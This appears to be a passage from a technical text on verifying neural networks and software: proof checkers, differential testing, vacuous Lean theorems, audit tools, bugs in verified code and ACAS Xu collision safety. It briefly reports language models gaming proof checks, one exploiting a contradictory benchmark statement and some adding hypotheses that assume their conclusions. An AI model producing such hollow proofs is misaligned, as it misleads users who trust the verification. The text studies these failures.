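Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proof production to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. They tested it on four properties of each of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Marabou found no counterexample in 113 of the 180 cases, and its proofs for those cases had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread across 16 of the 113 proofs.

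The SMT solver cvc5 then confirmed that all 77 cases were impossible. Marabou's answers for them were right, but its certificates were wrong, probably because of rounding. Without the checker, nobody would have known which leaves to recheck. Recording the proofs increased Marabou's running time by only 5.7% on average.

The checker was an unverified C++ program that also used floating-point numbers. Marabou also simplifies each question before it starts recording the proof, and the proofs do not cover this step. If the simplification wrongly removed some inputs, the checker could accept a valid proof for the remaining ones.

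Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. Their version, Imarabou, computes with exact numbers. They proved that its use of Farkas' lemma is sound, and separately that the two cases of a ReLU cover all possibilities. They left proving the combined theorem for future work. It would establish that whenever Imarabou accepts a proof, the question has no counterexample.

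On 90 questions about a robot's navigation network, the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof, while Imarabou, which uses exact arithmetic, took about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Both accepted every proof. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to data structures they chose to make Imarabou easier to verify, so a faster exact checker seems possible.

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes Imarabou as the first certified proof checker for neural-network verification and lists support for other solvers as remaining work. Two later papers also rely on exact fractions. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check a certificate grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational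 Certificates* (2025) shows that a certificate of impossibility needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, where d is the dimension of the problem. Both results suggest that exact checking could be practical, though the first of these two papers supports its design with a worked example and makes no performance claims.

| Checker | Arithmetic | Formal proof about the checker |
|---|---|---|
| TorchLean, MNIST-FC runs | 64-bit floating point | Some of the bounding rules, but not the rounding in these runs |
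| Marabou's C++ checker | Floating point | None |
| Imarabou | Exact | Core steps, but not the whole program |

An exact checker still proves a property of the real-valued network. To cover a float32 program whose output is within ε of the exact output, the checker would have to confirm y < 2.5 − ε.

### Differential testing in Cedar

Certificates work for questions whose answers are easy to check. A compiler's output or a fast GPU kernel usually comes without a certificate, so developers test it against a reference.

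Amazon Web Services used differential testing for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its developers wrote an executable model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it, such as that it denies a request if one rule permits the request and another forbids it. They wrote the production version separately in Rust, where they could optimize it freely. The differential tests run both versions on randomly generated rules, data and requests, and report any difference.

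*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that work on the proofs uncovered four bugs in the component that checks rules before use. Differential testing, together with random tests of properties outside the Lean model, uncovered 21 more. This is good evidence that the two methods find different mistakes. A proof about the Lean model cannot reveal an error that exists only in the Rust code.

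The Lean theorems do not automatically hold for the Rust version, since the tests cover only some of its inputs. Comparing the two versions' outputs is simple because both return "allow" or "deny". Two floating-point programs can return different numbers and both be correct, so developers have to decide how much difference to accept before comparing them.

### Cross-checks in lean4-mlir

Koonce's lean4-mlir project compares its gradients with independent calculations in several ways. The simplest is a finite difference, which estimates a derivative from two nearby values:

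(f(x + h) − f(x − h))/(2h)

*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* reports 25 such checks in 64-bit arithmetic with h = 10⁻⁵. The largest errors were typically about 10⁻¹¹, roughly what one would expect if f and its derivatives have size about 1. Approximating the curve by a straight line then causes an error of about h²/6, or 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and rounding adds about 10⁻¹⁶/h, or 10⁻¹¹. In float32, rounding error alone would be about 0.006, enough to hide many mistakes.

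These checks run in Python on the formulas printed in the book. They can reveal where a formula in the text differs from the one in the theorem, which Lean cannot detect. They do not run the compiled GPU code. They also fail at kinks, such as x = 0 for ReLU, where the finite difference is 1/2 but the program returns 0 by convention.

For the compiled code, the project has a second generator of about 1,100 lines, which writes a JAX program from the same description of the network. The loss comparison in the first section used this setup, and the losses agreed to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the plain network and 10⁻⁴ with batch normalization. A classifier that gives ten digits equal probability has a loss of about 2.3, and float32 numbers near 2.3 are 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so the plain network's losses agree about as closely as float32 allows.

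In another test, Koonce trains nine tiny networks for one step, each with a different kind of layer, and compares the next loss with JAX's. The losses differed by one or two float32 spacings. A wrong axis or a reversed sign would usually change the loss by much more, but an error in a single entry of the gradient can have almost no effect on it. If the correct entry is 0.001 and the step size is 0.1, returning 0 instead would change the loss by only about 10⁻⁷. Comparing the gradients entry by entry would reveal the error.

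A third test compiles the generated StableHLO text, runs it on a CPU and a GPU, and compares the results with calculations in NumPy, Python's standard array library. The results agreed to about 10⁻⁶. This test could catch a printer that writes the wrong dimension, an error the bridge theorems cannot catch.

### Errors that the tests miss

Differential testing finds an error only if the two programs give different results. Koonce's two generators read the same network description, so if it specifies the wrong padding, both programs will use that padding and agree. The programs can also share a compiler. The reported comparison used IREE for one and XLA, which JAX uses, for the other. But lean4-mlir now trains through XLA by default, so comparing the default version with JAX could miss a bug in XLA. Keeping IREE as a second compiler is therefore useful.

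The tests must also include an input that exposes the error. In the earlier softplus example, the wrong derivative was 1/(1 + eˣ) instead of eˣ/(1 + eˣ). Both equal 1/2 at x = 0, so a test there passes. At x = 1, the wrong formula gives 0.27 and the correct one gives 0.73. A programmer might naturally start all tests from zero, which is the only input where the two formulas agree.

Random tests can show that two programs rarely disagree, but only on inputs like those tested. If the programs agree on 10,000 images drawn at random from those the system will receive, then with 95% confidence they disagree on fewer than about 0.03% of such images. This bound doesn't cover images that an attacker chooses, or different kinds of images that the system receives later. For these, developers need inputs designed to cause trouble, such as negative numbers, NaNs, ties and near-zero margins.

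### Choosing a tolerance

An agreement test needs a tolerance large enough to allow harmless rounding differences but small enough to catch bugs. Rounding theory gives a starting point, because two float32 programs that are each within E of the exact result differ by at most 2E. For a score in the digit classifier, E is γ₆₄ times the sum of the products' absolute values. If that sum is 3 for an image, the two programs' scores should differ by at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. A larger difference means at least one program does more than reorder a sum.

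The application limits how large the tolerance can be. If a test compares the program's scores for an image with those of an exact model, a tolerance of t on each score guarantees the same answer only if the leading score is ahead by more than 2t. When rounding alone requires a tolerance of at least half that lead, the test cannot show whether the answer is safe.

For the network with batch normalization, the worst-case relative error of a sum of 100,000 numbers is about 0.006. If the errors were random, the expected error would be roughly 2 × 10⁻⁵. The observed 10⁻⁴ lies between these figures, so Koonce's explanation that the compilers add in different orders is plausible. But a real mistake could also fit within that tolerance. For example, if one program divides by N to compute the variance and the other divides by N − 1, their normalized values differ by only about 5 parts in a million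 when N = 100,000.

Running both programs in 64-bit arithmetic would distinguish the two explanations. A rounding difference of 10⁻⁴ should shrink to around 2 × 10⁻¹³, whereas a difference caused by confusing N with N − 1 would stay the same. A test with N = 4 would also make the mistake obvious, because the values would differ by about 15%.

Some tests need no tolerance. When weights and inputs are small whole numbers, float32 sums are exact, so any difference is a bug. The same holds for individual operations when the reference is a bit-level model. FloatLib's developers compared its arithmetic with TestFloat in this way.

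### Recording what was only tested

Agreement in tests does not become a theorem, but a theorem can state it as an assumption. George and colleagues give a template for this. With simplified names, its condition for addition looks like this:

```lean
class NativeAddAgrees : Prop where
  agrees : ∀ a b, finite a → finite b → finite (a + b) →
    bits (nativeAdd a b) = modelAdd (bits a) (bits b)
```

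Here `nativeAdd` is the deployed program's addition and `modelAdd` is IEEE32Exec's. The template has similar conditions for multiplication and ReLU. A theorem about the deployed program can take such a class as a hypothesis, and differential tests provide evidence that the hypothesis is true on a particular machine. The assumption is visible in the theorem's statement, but an axiom audit will not list it, as with Koonce's rounding bound. A theorem that depends on untested hardware can therefore have the same clean audit as one that depends on nothing outside Lean.

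## What a count of proved theorems measures

A project's total number of theorems also does not reveal hypotheses that an axiom audit leaves out, but many Lean projects advertise such a total along with the absence of `sorry`. Koonce's lean4-mlir has three such totals. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* reports 48 theorems about vector-Jacobian products, 421 theorems that passed an axiom audit, and 49 theorems re-checked by comparator, Lean's official tool for that purpose.

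### Three totals for one project

The 48 theorems are the project's main results. Each one proves the backward pass correct for one layer, operation or whole network. The 421 also include theorems about forward graphs and generated code, and 38 about rounding and when a training step lowers the loss. For all of these, the audit checks only which axioms the proofs depend on. The 49 are a selection of main results and basic rules of differentiation, which the book calls "illustrative rather than exhaustive".

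Theorems that count equally in a total can differ greatly in content. For ReLU, max-pooling and the whole digit network, the `correct` field of the VJP holds by definition. Comparator therefore also checks separate versions for these three that have real proofs and apply to inputs away from the kinks. The bound of 5,100 on the rounding error of a score is also a theorem, although it is far too large to be useful.

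A developer can also change a total without proving anything new. Take a theorem about the integer ReLU from the first section:

```lean
theorem relu_bounds (x : Int) : 0 ≤ relu x ∧ x ≤ relu x := by
  unfold relu
  omega
```

Proving the two halves separately would make two theorems. Restating the first half as "relu x is never less than 0" would make three, but nobody would know any more about ReLU.

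Wrong functions can also satisfy both halves. The absolute value |x| does, but for x = −2 it returns 2, where ReLU returns 0. Adding the theorem that relu x always equals either x or 0 would exclude |x| and every other wrong function. I find it more informative to ask which wrong programs a set of theorems excludes than to count the theorems.

General theorems lower the total. The book's theorem about dense layers covers every size, but three separate theorems for the digit network's three layers would add more to the count while covering only those layers. A total can also stay the same while a project improves. When Koonce replaced his axioms about derivatives with proofs, each main theorem that had relied on them still counted as one theorem, but it now depended on fewer axioms.

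Totals from different projects are even harder to compare. *Binary Belief Propagation Fixed Points* (2026) reports 5,452 theorems among 6,709 declarations, but its audit includes private and auxiliary declarations, some of which Lean typically generates automatically. *CrossCheck I* (2026), which bounds the resources that programs use when they run, reports 499 theorems in about 11,000 lines, but the difference between the two totals does not show which project proved more.

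### Proved theorems with little content

Lean accepts each of the following theorems, and an axiom audit would find nothing wrong with them. The first has contradictory hypotheses. Suppose someone wants to use the digit classifier's margin but forgets to restrict it to images near one test image:

```lean
theorem anything (W : Fin 10 → Fin 64 → ℝ) (m : ℝ)
    (hm : 0 < m)
    (margin : ∀ x : Fin 64 → ℝ, (∀ j, 0 ≤ x j ∧ x j ≤ 1) →
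      m ≤ (∑ j, W 3 j * x j) - (∑ j, W 8 j * x j))
    (P : Prop) : P := by
  exfalso
  have h := margin 0 (by simp)
  simp at h
  linarith
```

For an entirely black image, where all scores are 0, the hypothesis `margin` gives m ≤ 0, which contradicts 0 < m. No classifier satisfies both hypotheses, so they imply any statement P, including "this classifier is safe" and "1 = 2".

The same thing happened in CombiBench, a set of competition problems in Lean. One problem concerns infinite words that repeat with a smallest period N. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the Lean version included the condition that 0 is not a period. But shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is always a period under Lean's definition. A language model used this contradiction to "prove" the problem. The Lean kernel correctly accepted the proof, and CombiBench's maintainers have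 since corrected the statement.

In the second example, the theorem assumes what it should prove. `Image` stands for a list of 64 brightness values:

```lean
theorem always_three (R : Set Image) (label : Image → Nat)
    (h : ∀ x ∈ R, label x = 3) :
    ∀ x ∈ R, label x = 3 := h
```

The assumption is easy to see in three lines of Lean, but in a large project it may have a technical name or be one field of a long structure. *Ripple* (2026), a mostly AI-written Lean library about computing with chemical reactions, reports that language models of the GPT-5.4 generation often added a hypothesis that implicitly assumed the conclusion.

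An assumption can also be reasonable, like the rounding bound that Koonce's theorems take as a hypothesis. The reader still needs to know whether anyone has shown that the bound holds for the system in question.

A typo in a definition can make a property true of everything:

```lean
def Robust (label : Image → Nat) (x : Image) (δ : ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ y, dist x y ≤ δ → label y = label y

theorem all_robust (label : Image → Nat) (x : Image) (δ : ℝ) :
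    Robust label x δ := fun _ _ => rfl
```

The last `label y` in the definition should be `label x`. The current definition makes every classifier robust, even one whose answer changes whenever a pixel changes.

The fourth example relies on a default value. Lean's real numbers have x/0 = 0, for the same reason that Mathlib gives every function a derivative everywhere: operations are easier to work with if they always return something. Suppose a developer measures relative error as |impl − spec|/|spec|, and the correct output is 0:

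```lean
theorem small_error (impl ε : ℝ) (h : 0 ≤ ε) :
    |impl - 0| / |(0 : ℝ)| ≤ ε := by
  simpa using h
```

When spec is 0, a program that returns 1,000 has a relative error of 0 by this measure. The usual rounding bound, |impl − spec| ≤ ε|spec|, avoids the division and correctly requires impl to be 0.

### What sorry-free papers disclose

Several papers from 2026 advertise developments without `sorry` and also explain what their proofs leave out. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) studies whether AI coding agents that revise their own work run into diminishing returns, and its mathematics was checked in Lean with "no axiom and no sorry". One theorem bounds an agent's error on new tasks, but it takes its main ingredient, a statistical result that Schapire and colleagues published in 1998, as a hypothesis.

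The paper openly says that such statistical parts are "encoded as explicit hypotheses rather than derived". Its main conclusions do not use the theorem, and another of its results does rest on Mathlib's probability library. The central theorem is elementary. If an agent's work has a quality between 0 and 1, and round t raises the expected quality by at least ηₜ > 0, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − (initial quality)

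so the guaranteed gains must shrink towards zero. Lean confirms the algebra, but as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note, it cannot confirm that real agents improve in every round.

The researchers had conjectured that picking the best answer from several agents could beat the best single agent's limit. While formalizing this in Lean, they found a counterexample in which two agents each reach a different answer of equal value. The number of theorems does not measure this benefit of the proof effort.

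In *Beyond Natural Language*, He and Liu (2026) present LARA, a language for recording research claims along with the evidence for them and objections to them. Their Lean development has about 117,000 lines and fully covers 34 of 35 listed results. The public theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, but "some executable examples additionally trust native evaluation" through `native_decide`, which runs compiled code. This exception is minor because the examples only illustrate the theory.

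Native evaluation matters more when the main theorem depends on it. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) proves an inequality by checking large tables of exact numbers. It reports that its final theorem depends on no `sorry`, but on 1,215 axioms besides the standard three. Lean generated all 1,215 for compiled calculations, and they all rest on the same assumption, that Lean's compiler and runtime calculate correctly. They are therefore not 1,215 separate risks, and a count of axioms can mislead as much as a count of theorems. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) avoids this assumption by banning `native_decide` and having the Lean kernel do the calculations, which is much slower.

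Formal proofs sometimes cover only part of a paper. In *When Can Depth Replace Precision?*, Soltanalian (2026) asks whether adding layers to a neural network can make up for less precise numbers. Lean has checked twelve statements, which Soltanalian calls the paper's "exact discrete core". One group concerns updates that rounding erases. If a network starts at 0 and adds 1/30 in each of 30 layers, the exact result is 1. If it rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.1 after every layer, each update disappears and the result stays 0. The twelve statements do not include the paper's first main claim, which is about the error that remains as the number of layers grows without limit. Soltanalian also notes that checking a theorem does not show that the assumptions about a particular trained network are true.

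Insisting on complete proofs can still improve a theorem. In *Zero-Sorry Discipline*, a researcher describes proving a bound on how much information a language model loses when it stores intermediate values in fewer bits. The written argument relied on a well-known statistical property. In Lean, that property did not follow from the stated conditions, so the researcher had to add the hypothesis that the values are bounded. The count stayed at one theorem, but the theorem now included a condition that users have to check. This is one person's account of their own work, but Selsam and colleagues also found missing conditions when proofs failed.

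### What audits can detect

An axiom audit detects a hidden `sorry` or a declared axiom if it checks every dependency. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), which proves properties of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, reports that `#print axioms` can miss axioms reached through imported inductive types. The project instead uses a script that follows the dependencies of all 102,116 constants in its library, and it found only the three standard axioms. The project also replayed the compiled library with leanchecker, a checker that comes with Lean, but the paper warns that neither check "can judge whether a sentence fairly summarizes its theorem".

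Comparator protects against a different problem, a proof of something other than the requested statement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models try to settle conjectures, describes how it works:

1. The user supplies a trusted file with the statement to prove.
2. Comparator compiles this file and the submitted proof in isolated environments.
3. It checks that the statements are identical, along with every definition on which they depend.
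4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and replays it through the Lean kernel.

If a submission redefined `Robust` as `True`, the theorem's text would look unchanged, but the third step would reject the submission. If the trusted file itself contained `label y = label y`, comparator would accept the proof. A person therefore still has to read the trusted file, which is easier if it is short. The trusted file in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) has 30 lines, and a mathematician can check it without reading the rest of the project. Koonce wrote both the statements and the proofs for lean4-mlir, so comparator is useful there mainly for its separate replay and axiom check.

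Other checks look for contradictory hypotheses. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes one that replaces a theorem's conclusion with an unknown proposition and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, and the hypotheses probably contradict each other. The check would flag `anything` above. The researchers added it after a case from a standard reference work on mathematical functions. An English back-translation of the Lean statement had looked faithful, but two hypotheses, about the order and completeness of a list of zeros, could not both hold. The check can miss a contradiction that the proof does not use.

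A non-vacuity witness is more direct. It is an additional theorem that gives a case in which all the hypotheses hold. For the digit classifier, a witness could be a set of weights and a test image with a positive margin. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues supply witnesses for many of their results. Koonce uses exact arithmetic, in which the rounding error is 0, to show that his rounding hypothesis is satisfiable. This rules out a contradiction in the hypothesis, but a witness closer to float32 would be more convincing, because exact arithmetic doesn't need a rounding theorem.

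One can also test a Lean development by trying to break it. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper, takes some published results as hypotheses. If one of them were false as written in Lean, the main theorems would hold vacuously. The researchers gave an AI agent several hours to prove a stronger theorem than they thought possible, or to refute one of the hypotheses. They also replaced hypotheses with proofs one by one. A failed attempt to break the development is good evidence against an easy contradiction, but it does not show that the definitions match the ones geometers use.

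| Check | What it establishes | Example that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| No `sorry` in the source | Nobody left a marked gap in these files | A declared axiom that assumes the result |
| Complete axiom listing | The proof uses only the listed axioms | A hypothesis that assumes the result |
| Comparator | The proof establishes the trusted statement | A typo in the trusted statement |
| Replacing the conclusion | The proof depends on its conclusion | A contradiction the proof does not use |
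| Non-vacuity witness | The hypotheses hold in at least one case | A theorem that never applies to the deployed system |

All five could succeed even if the theorem were about the wrong padding or bias. Finding such an error requires comparing the Lean definition with the program, as in the earlier code-to-proof checklist.

### Bugs found in verified software

Tests of verified programs show where errors remain in practice. lean-zip is a Lean implementation of the compression format zlib, which ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems is

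decompress(compress(x)) = x for every x shorter than 2^30 bytes

where x is a sequence of bytes. The equation alone would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, so it does not show that other programs can read the output. lean-zip has further proofs about parts of the format, such as its checksum.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes how a programmer had an AI agent attack lean-zip. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so the agent would not assume the code had no bugs. The agent used fuzzers, tools that run a program on many altered inputs and watch for crashes and memory errors. Sixteen fuzzers ran lean-zip 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours.

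They found no memory error in the verified code. They did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory and calculates this sum modulo 2^64. For n = 2^64 − 1, the result is

(2^64 − 1) + 24 − 2^64 = 23

The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes but allows a read of up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file with an enormous stated size for its contents could trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

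The other finding was a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. The code used the size stated in the file without checking it against the file's actual length, then ran out of memory. Nobody had proved any theorem about this part. Trying to prove that it rejects impossible sizes could have exposed the mistake, but no theorem about lean-zip's own code could have revealed the error in the runtime.

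The theorems may be only part of the reason that over 100 million runs produced no memory errors. Ordinary Lean code is designed to prevent reads outside an array even without any proofs about it, and the unverified archive reader also had no memory error of its own. The theorem covers whether decompression returns the right bytes, and the runs are weaker evidence of that because the tools mainly detect crashes and memory errors.

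In 2011, Yang and colleagues reported a similar division in compilers. They had tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. One of them was CompCert, much of which has a formal correctness proof. As the lean-zip post recounts, the tests found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization passes but did find some in its unverified front end. Csmith also found many optimization bugs in GCC and LLVM, so the tests were able to detect bugs of that kind. This is better evidence for the value of proofs than the lean-zip result because it includes a comparison with unverified compilers.

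In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three verified systems that coordinate several computers, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Most arose where verified code met unverified code, for example because a network or file operation did not behave as the proof assumed. They found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, which are hard to get right.

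These studies suggest that proofs work well for the code they cover, and that testers should concentrate on the assumptions about the parts it interacts with. For a neural network, those parts include the code that loads images, the printer that writes StableHLO, the compiler and the GPU routines. The number of theorems about the network's layers doesn't measure how reliable those parts are.

### What to report beside a count

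Readers can judge a verified system much better if its developers state the main theorem in words. For lean4-mlir's digit classifier, the statement could be "Over the real numbers, the graph from which the backward code is printed computes the exact gradient." Readers can then see that the theorem is about gradients, not accuracy or robustness, and that it does not cover rounding.

Developers should list the theorems' hypotheses beside the count, including any inside definitions. *KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, reports which hypotheses each proof uses and which ones the theorem lists but the proof never needs. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes checking that every hypothesis in Lean has a counterpart in the paper and that every condition in the paper has one in Lean. Developers should also report whether they have proved each hypothesis for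 the deployed system, tested it or only assumed it.

The share of executed code that the proofs cover is harder to express as a number. A neural network spends most of its running time on matrix products, so a proof about one routine could cover 95% of the running time but almost none of the lines of code. In lean-zip, a few unverified lines were enough to crash the program. A list of the parts without proofs is therefore more useful than a percentage alone.

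LARA shows that this share can be small even when the development is large. Users run a production checker written in Haskell, and strictly speaking, the 117,000 lines of Lean cover none of that code. He and Liu compared the Haskell checker with the Lean version on 673 inputs that should produce a verdict and 66 malformed ones, and the two agreed on all of them. This is good evidence that they agree on such inputs, but He and Liu state clearly that it is not a proof.

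Developers should also list the trusted components. He and Liu name nine for LARA, from the parser to the code that reports errors. *CrossCheck I* lists an unverified parser for its certificates. It also assumes that a program's running time matches the cost that its theorems bound, which depends on the target machine. For lean4-mlir's digit classifier, the whole report could fit in a small table:

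| Item | Entry for the gradient theorem |
|---|---|
| Theorem in words | The backward graph computes the exact gradient over the real numbers |
| Hypotheses | No value entering a ReLU is exactly 0 |
| Executed code with a proof | None directly; the proof covers the graph from which the code is printed |
| Executed code without a proof | Data loading, weight initialization, the training loop, the compiled GPU program |
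| Trusted components | Lean kernel, StableHLO printer, StableHLO compiler (IREE in the book's account), GPU libraries and hardware |
| Tested, not proved | Agreement with JAX and NumPy on selected inputs |

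## From a proved network property to a safe application

Suppose developers close every gap described so far, and the digit classifier on the GPU provably outputs 3 for every image in the region R. A hospital now wants to use it to read the number of tablets on handwritten prescriptions. The theorem doesn't cover the paper, the scanner or the dispenser, which also affect whether patients get the right number.

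### Premises beyond the theorem

Write N for the deployed network, D for the inputs that the theorem covers and S for the acceptable outputs. The proved property has the form

N(x) ∈ S for every x in D.

It protects a patient only if four more premises hold:

- The property rules out the hazard. The theorem is about small changes to an image, but the danger is a wrong number of tablets. A classifier that misreads an untidy 8 as a 3 may do so for every similar image too.
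- Each input lies in D. Images in R differ from one test image by at most 0.02 per pixel. If someone writes the same 3 one pixel further to the right, some brightness values can change by almost 1.
- The input represents the situation correctly. If the scanner cuts off the first digit of a prescription for 13 tablets, the network correctly reads the remaining 3.
- The rest of the system acts correctly on the output. A dispenser can miscount, and a nurse can ignore a warning.

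An accident requires at least one of these premises to fail, so

Pr(accident) ≤ p_hazard + p_domain + p_input + p_action

where each term is the probability that the premise fails for a given prescription. The bound holds even if the failures are related. Suppose the scanner crops one prescription in 1,000 and the dispenser miscounts one in 10,000. These two terms add up to 0.0011, and a stronger theorem about the network would not reduce them.

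### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

The best-known example of this problem is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored its decisions in a table of over 2 GB, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate an early version of the table in less than 3 MB. Isac and colleagues later used the same networks to test Marabou's proofs.

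Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and both speeds. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, which means no turn, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network runs.

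Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a solver for networks with ReLUs and used it to check ten properties:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| φ1: for a distant, much slower intruder, the clear-of-conflict score stays below a threshold | 45 | Held for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| φ2: in similar conditions, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
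| φ3 and φ4: with an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises clear of conflict | 42 each | Held for all |
| φ5, φ6, φ9 and φ10: consistent advice in a particular region | 1 each | Held |
| φ7: with a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| φ8: with a large vertical separation and a previous weak left, the network advises weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Failed |

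Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that researchers used Reluplex to prove ten properties, but only six held for every network tested. Katz and colleagues considered the failures of φ2 acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. They planned to correct the failure of φ8, which was a real departure from the table, by retraining. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic without a guarantee of soundness.

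All ten properties are open-loop, meaning they concern the network's answer at a single moment. Suppose a network alternates every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn. It always advises a turn, so it satisfies φ3 and φ4, but the aircraft flies almost straight towards the intruder. Katz and colleagues suggested that future work check whether following the advice prevents collisions.

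### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022) carried out such a check in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They analysed the closed loop, in which the network gives new advice every second and the aircraft moves accordingly. Their assumptions favoured the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows advice at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. An encounter counts as unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

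The analysis runs backwards from the collision:

1. Divide all unsafe states into small cells by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, compute exactly which states could have led to it one second earlier.
3. Round those states to a grid, run the network on the grid points, and keep the states where it gives the advice that leads to the cell.
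4. Repeat until no states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If no cell leads back to that distance, a system that rounds its inputs in this way is safe. Otherwise, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks and use a finer grid if no collision occurs.

Bak and Tran usually found a collision with the original networks in less than a minute. In one case, the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft flew too slowly to get away. In another, the intruder approached from behind, and the aircraft was already moving out of its path until the network turned it back. In a third, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as one input angle jumped from −π to π. They suspect that this jump caused the collision.

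None of this contradicts Reluplex's results. Both can be correct because they are about different properties.

Bak and Tran also proved that the system with rounded inputs was safe when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 3.7 million checks and about 32 minutes. It does not cover the original networks, which do not round their inputs. A developer could deploy the rounded version instead, so that the proof applies to the deployed system. But at 964 feet per second, just below the proved range, the original networks caused a collision.

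Simulation found far fewer types of failure than the backward search. On average, 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 collisions with both aircraft at the same altitude and 0.07 with changing altitudes. Judging by the reported average speeds, the simulated collisions at equal altitude mostly involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, although the paper's text reverses the two. In 150 million such simulations, the aircraft never flew faster than about 452 feet per second in a collision, but the backward search found a collision at about 882.

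The starting positions and speeds were spread evenly over the permitted range, so these rates do not show how often collisions would occur in real traffic. Bak and Tran do not report running the original table on the same encounters. The networks may have made mistakes that the table would not, or the table's policy may have led to the collisions.

### Later work on collision avoidance

Later researchers tried other ways to connect the network's answers to the aircraft's movement. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) builds on a proof that certain actions in each state keep aircraft apart, so a verifier only has to show that the network chooses one of them. The resulting safety guarantee has no time limit, and the verifier does not need to simulate the flight. The paper applies this method to networks that advise climbing or descending.

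Christensen and colleagues take the original table as the specification. They run the network at every point of the table's grid. Wherever the network is wrong, they store the table's answer in a small lookup table called a safety net. The combined system checks the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. It therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point, even if the network is poor. With a good design, the network was right on at least 97% of the points. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than 10 times smaller for vertical advice.

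This solves the problem found with φ8, where the network disagreed with the table, but it doesn't establish whether the table itself prevents collisions. The guarantee covers only the grid points, so the designer has to decide what happens between them. The tests used simplified open-source systems, and the tables for the full versions are up to 10,000 times larger.

### MLCert and the average error

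Robustness theorems and closed-loop proofs cover every input in a stated set. In *Certifying the True Error* (2019), Bagnall and Stewart presented MLCert, which uses the proof assistant Coq to prove a statistical guarantee. Let P be the distribution from which examples come, and let err(h) be the probability that a model h mislabels a new example from P. The developer measures êrr(h), the share of mistakes on m independent test examples. If the developer fixed h before drawing them, Hoeffding's inequality gives

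Pr[err(h) > êrr(h) + ε] ≤ e^(−2mε²)

For 10,000 test images and ε = 0.0152, the right-hand side is about 0.01. If the classifier mislabels 2% of the test images, its true error is at most about 3.5%, unless the sample was among the roughly 1% for which this bound fails.

A bound based on the training data has to allow for the fact that training chose the model to fit those data. It must therefore hold for all models that training could have produced. If H is a finite set of such models,

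Pr[some h in H has err(h) > êrr(h) + ε] ≤ |H| e^(−2mε²)

If the digit classifier stores its 640 weights in 8 bits each, there are 2^5120 possible models. With 60,000 training images and the same 1% risk, ε is about 0.17, which is loose but still informative. Koonce's MNIST network has about 670,000 float32 weights, which would make ε about 11, a useless bound because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

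Both formulas assume that the examples are independent draws from the distribution that the system will meet in use. Several photographs of the same hand are not independent, which is one reason why the accuracy of Koonce's hand-sign network fell when he kept each hand on one side of the split. If the system later meets a different distribution Q, one can only conclude that

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + TV(P, Q)

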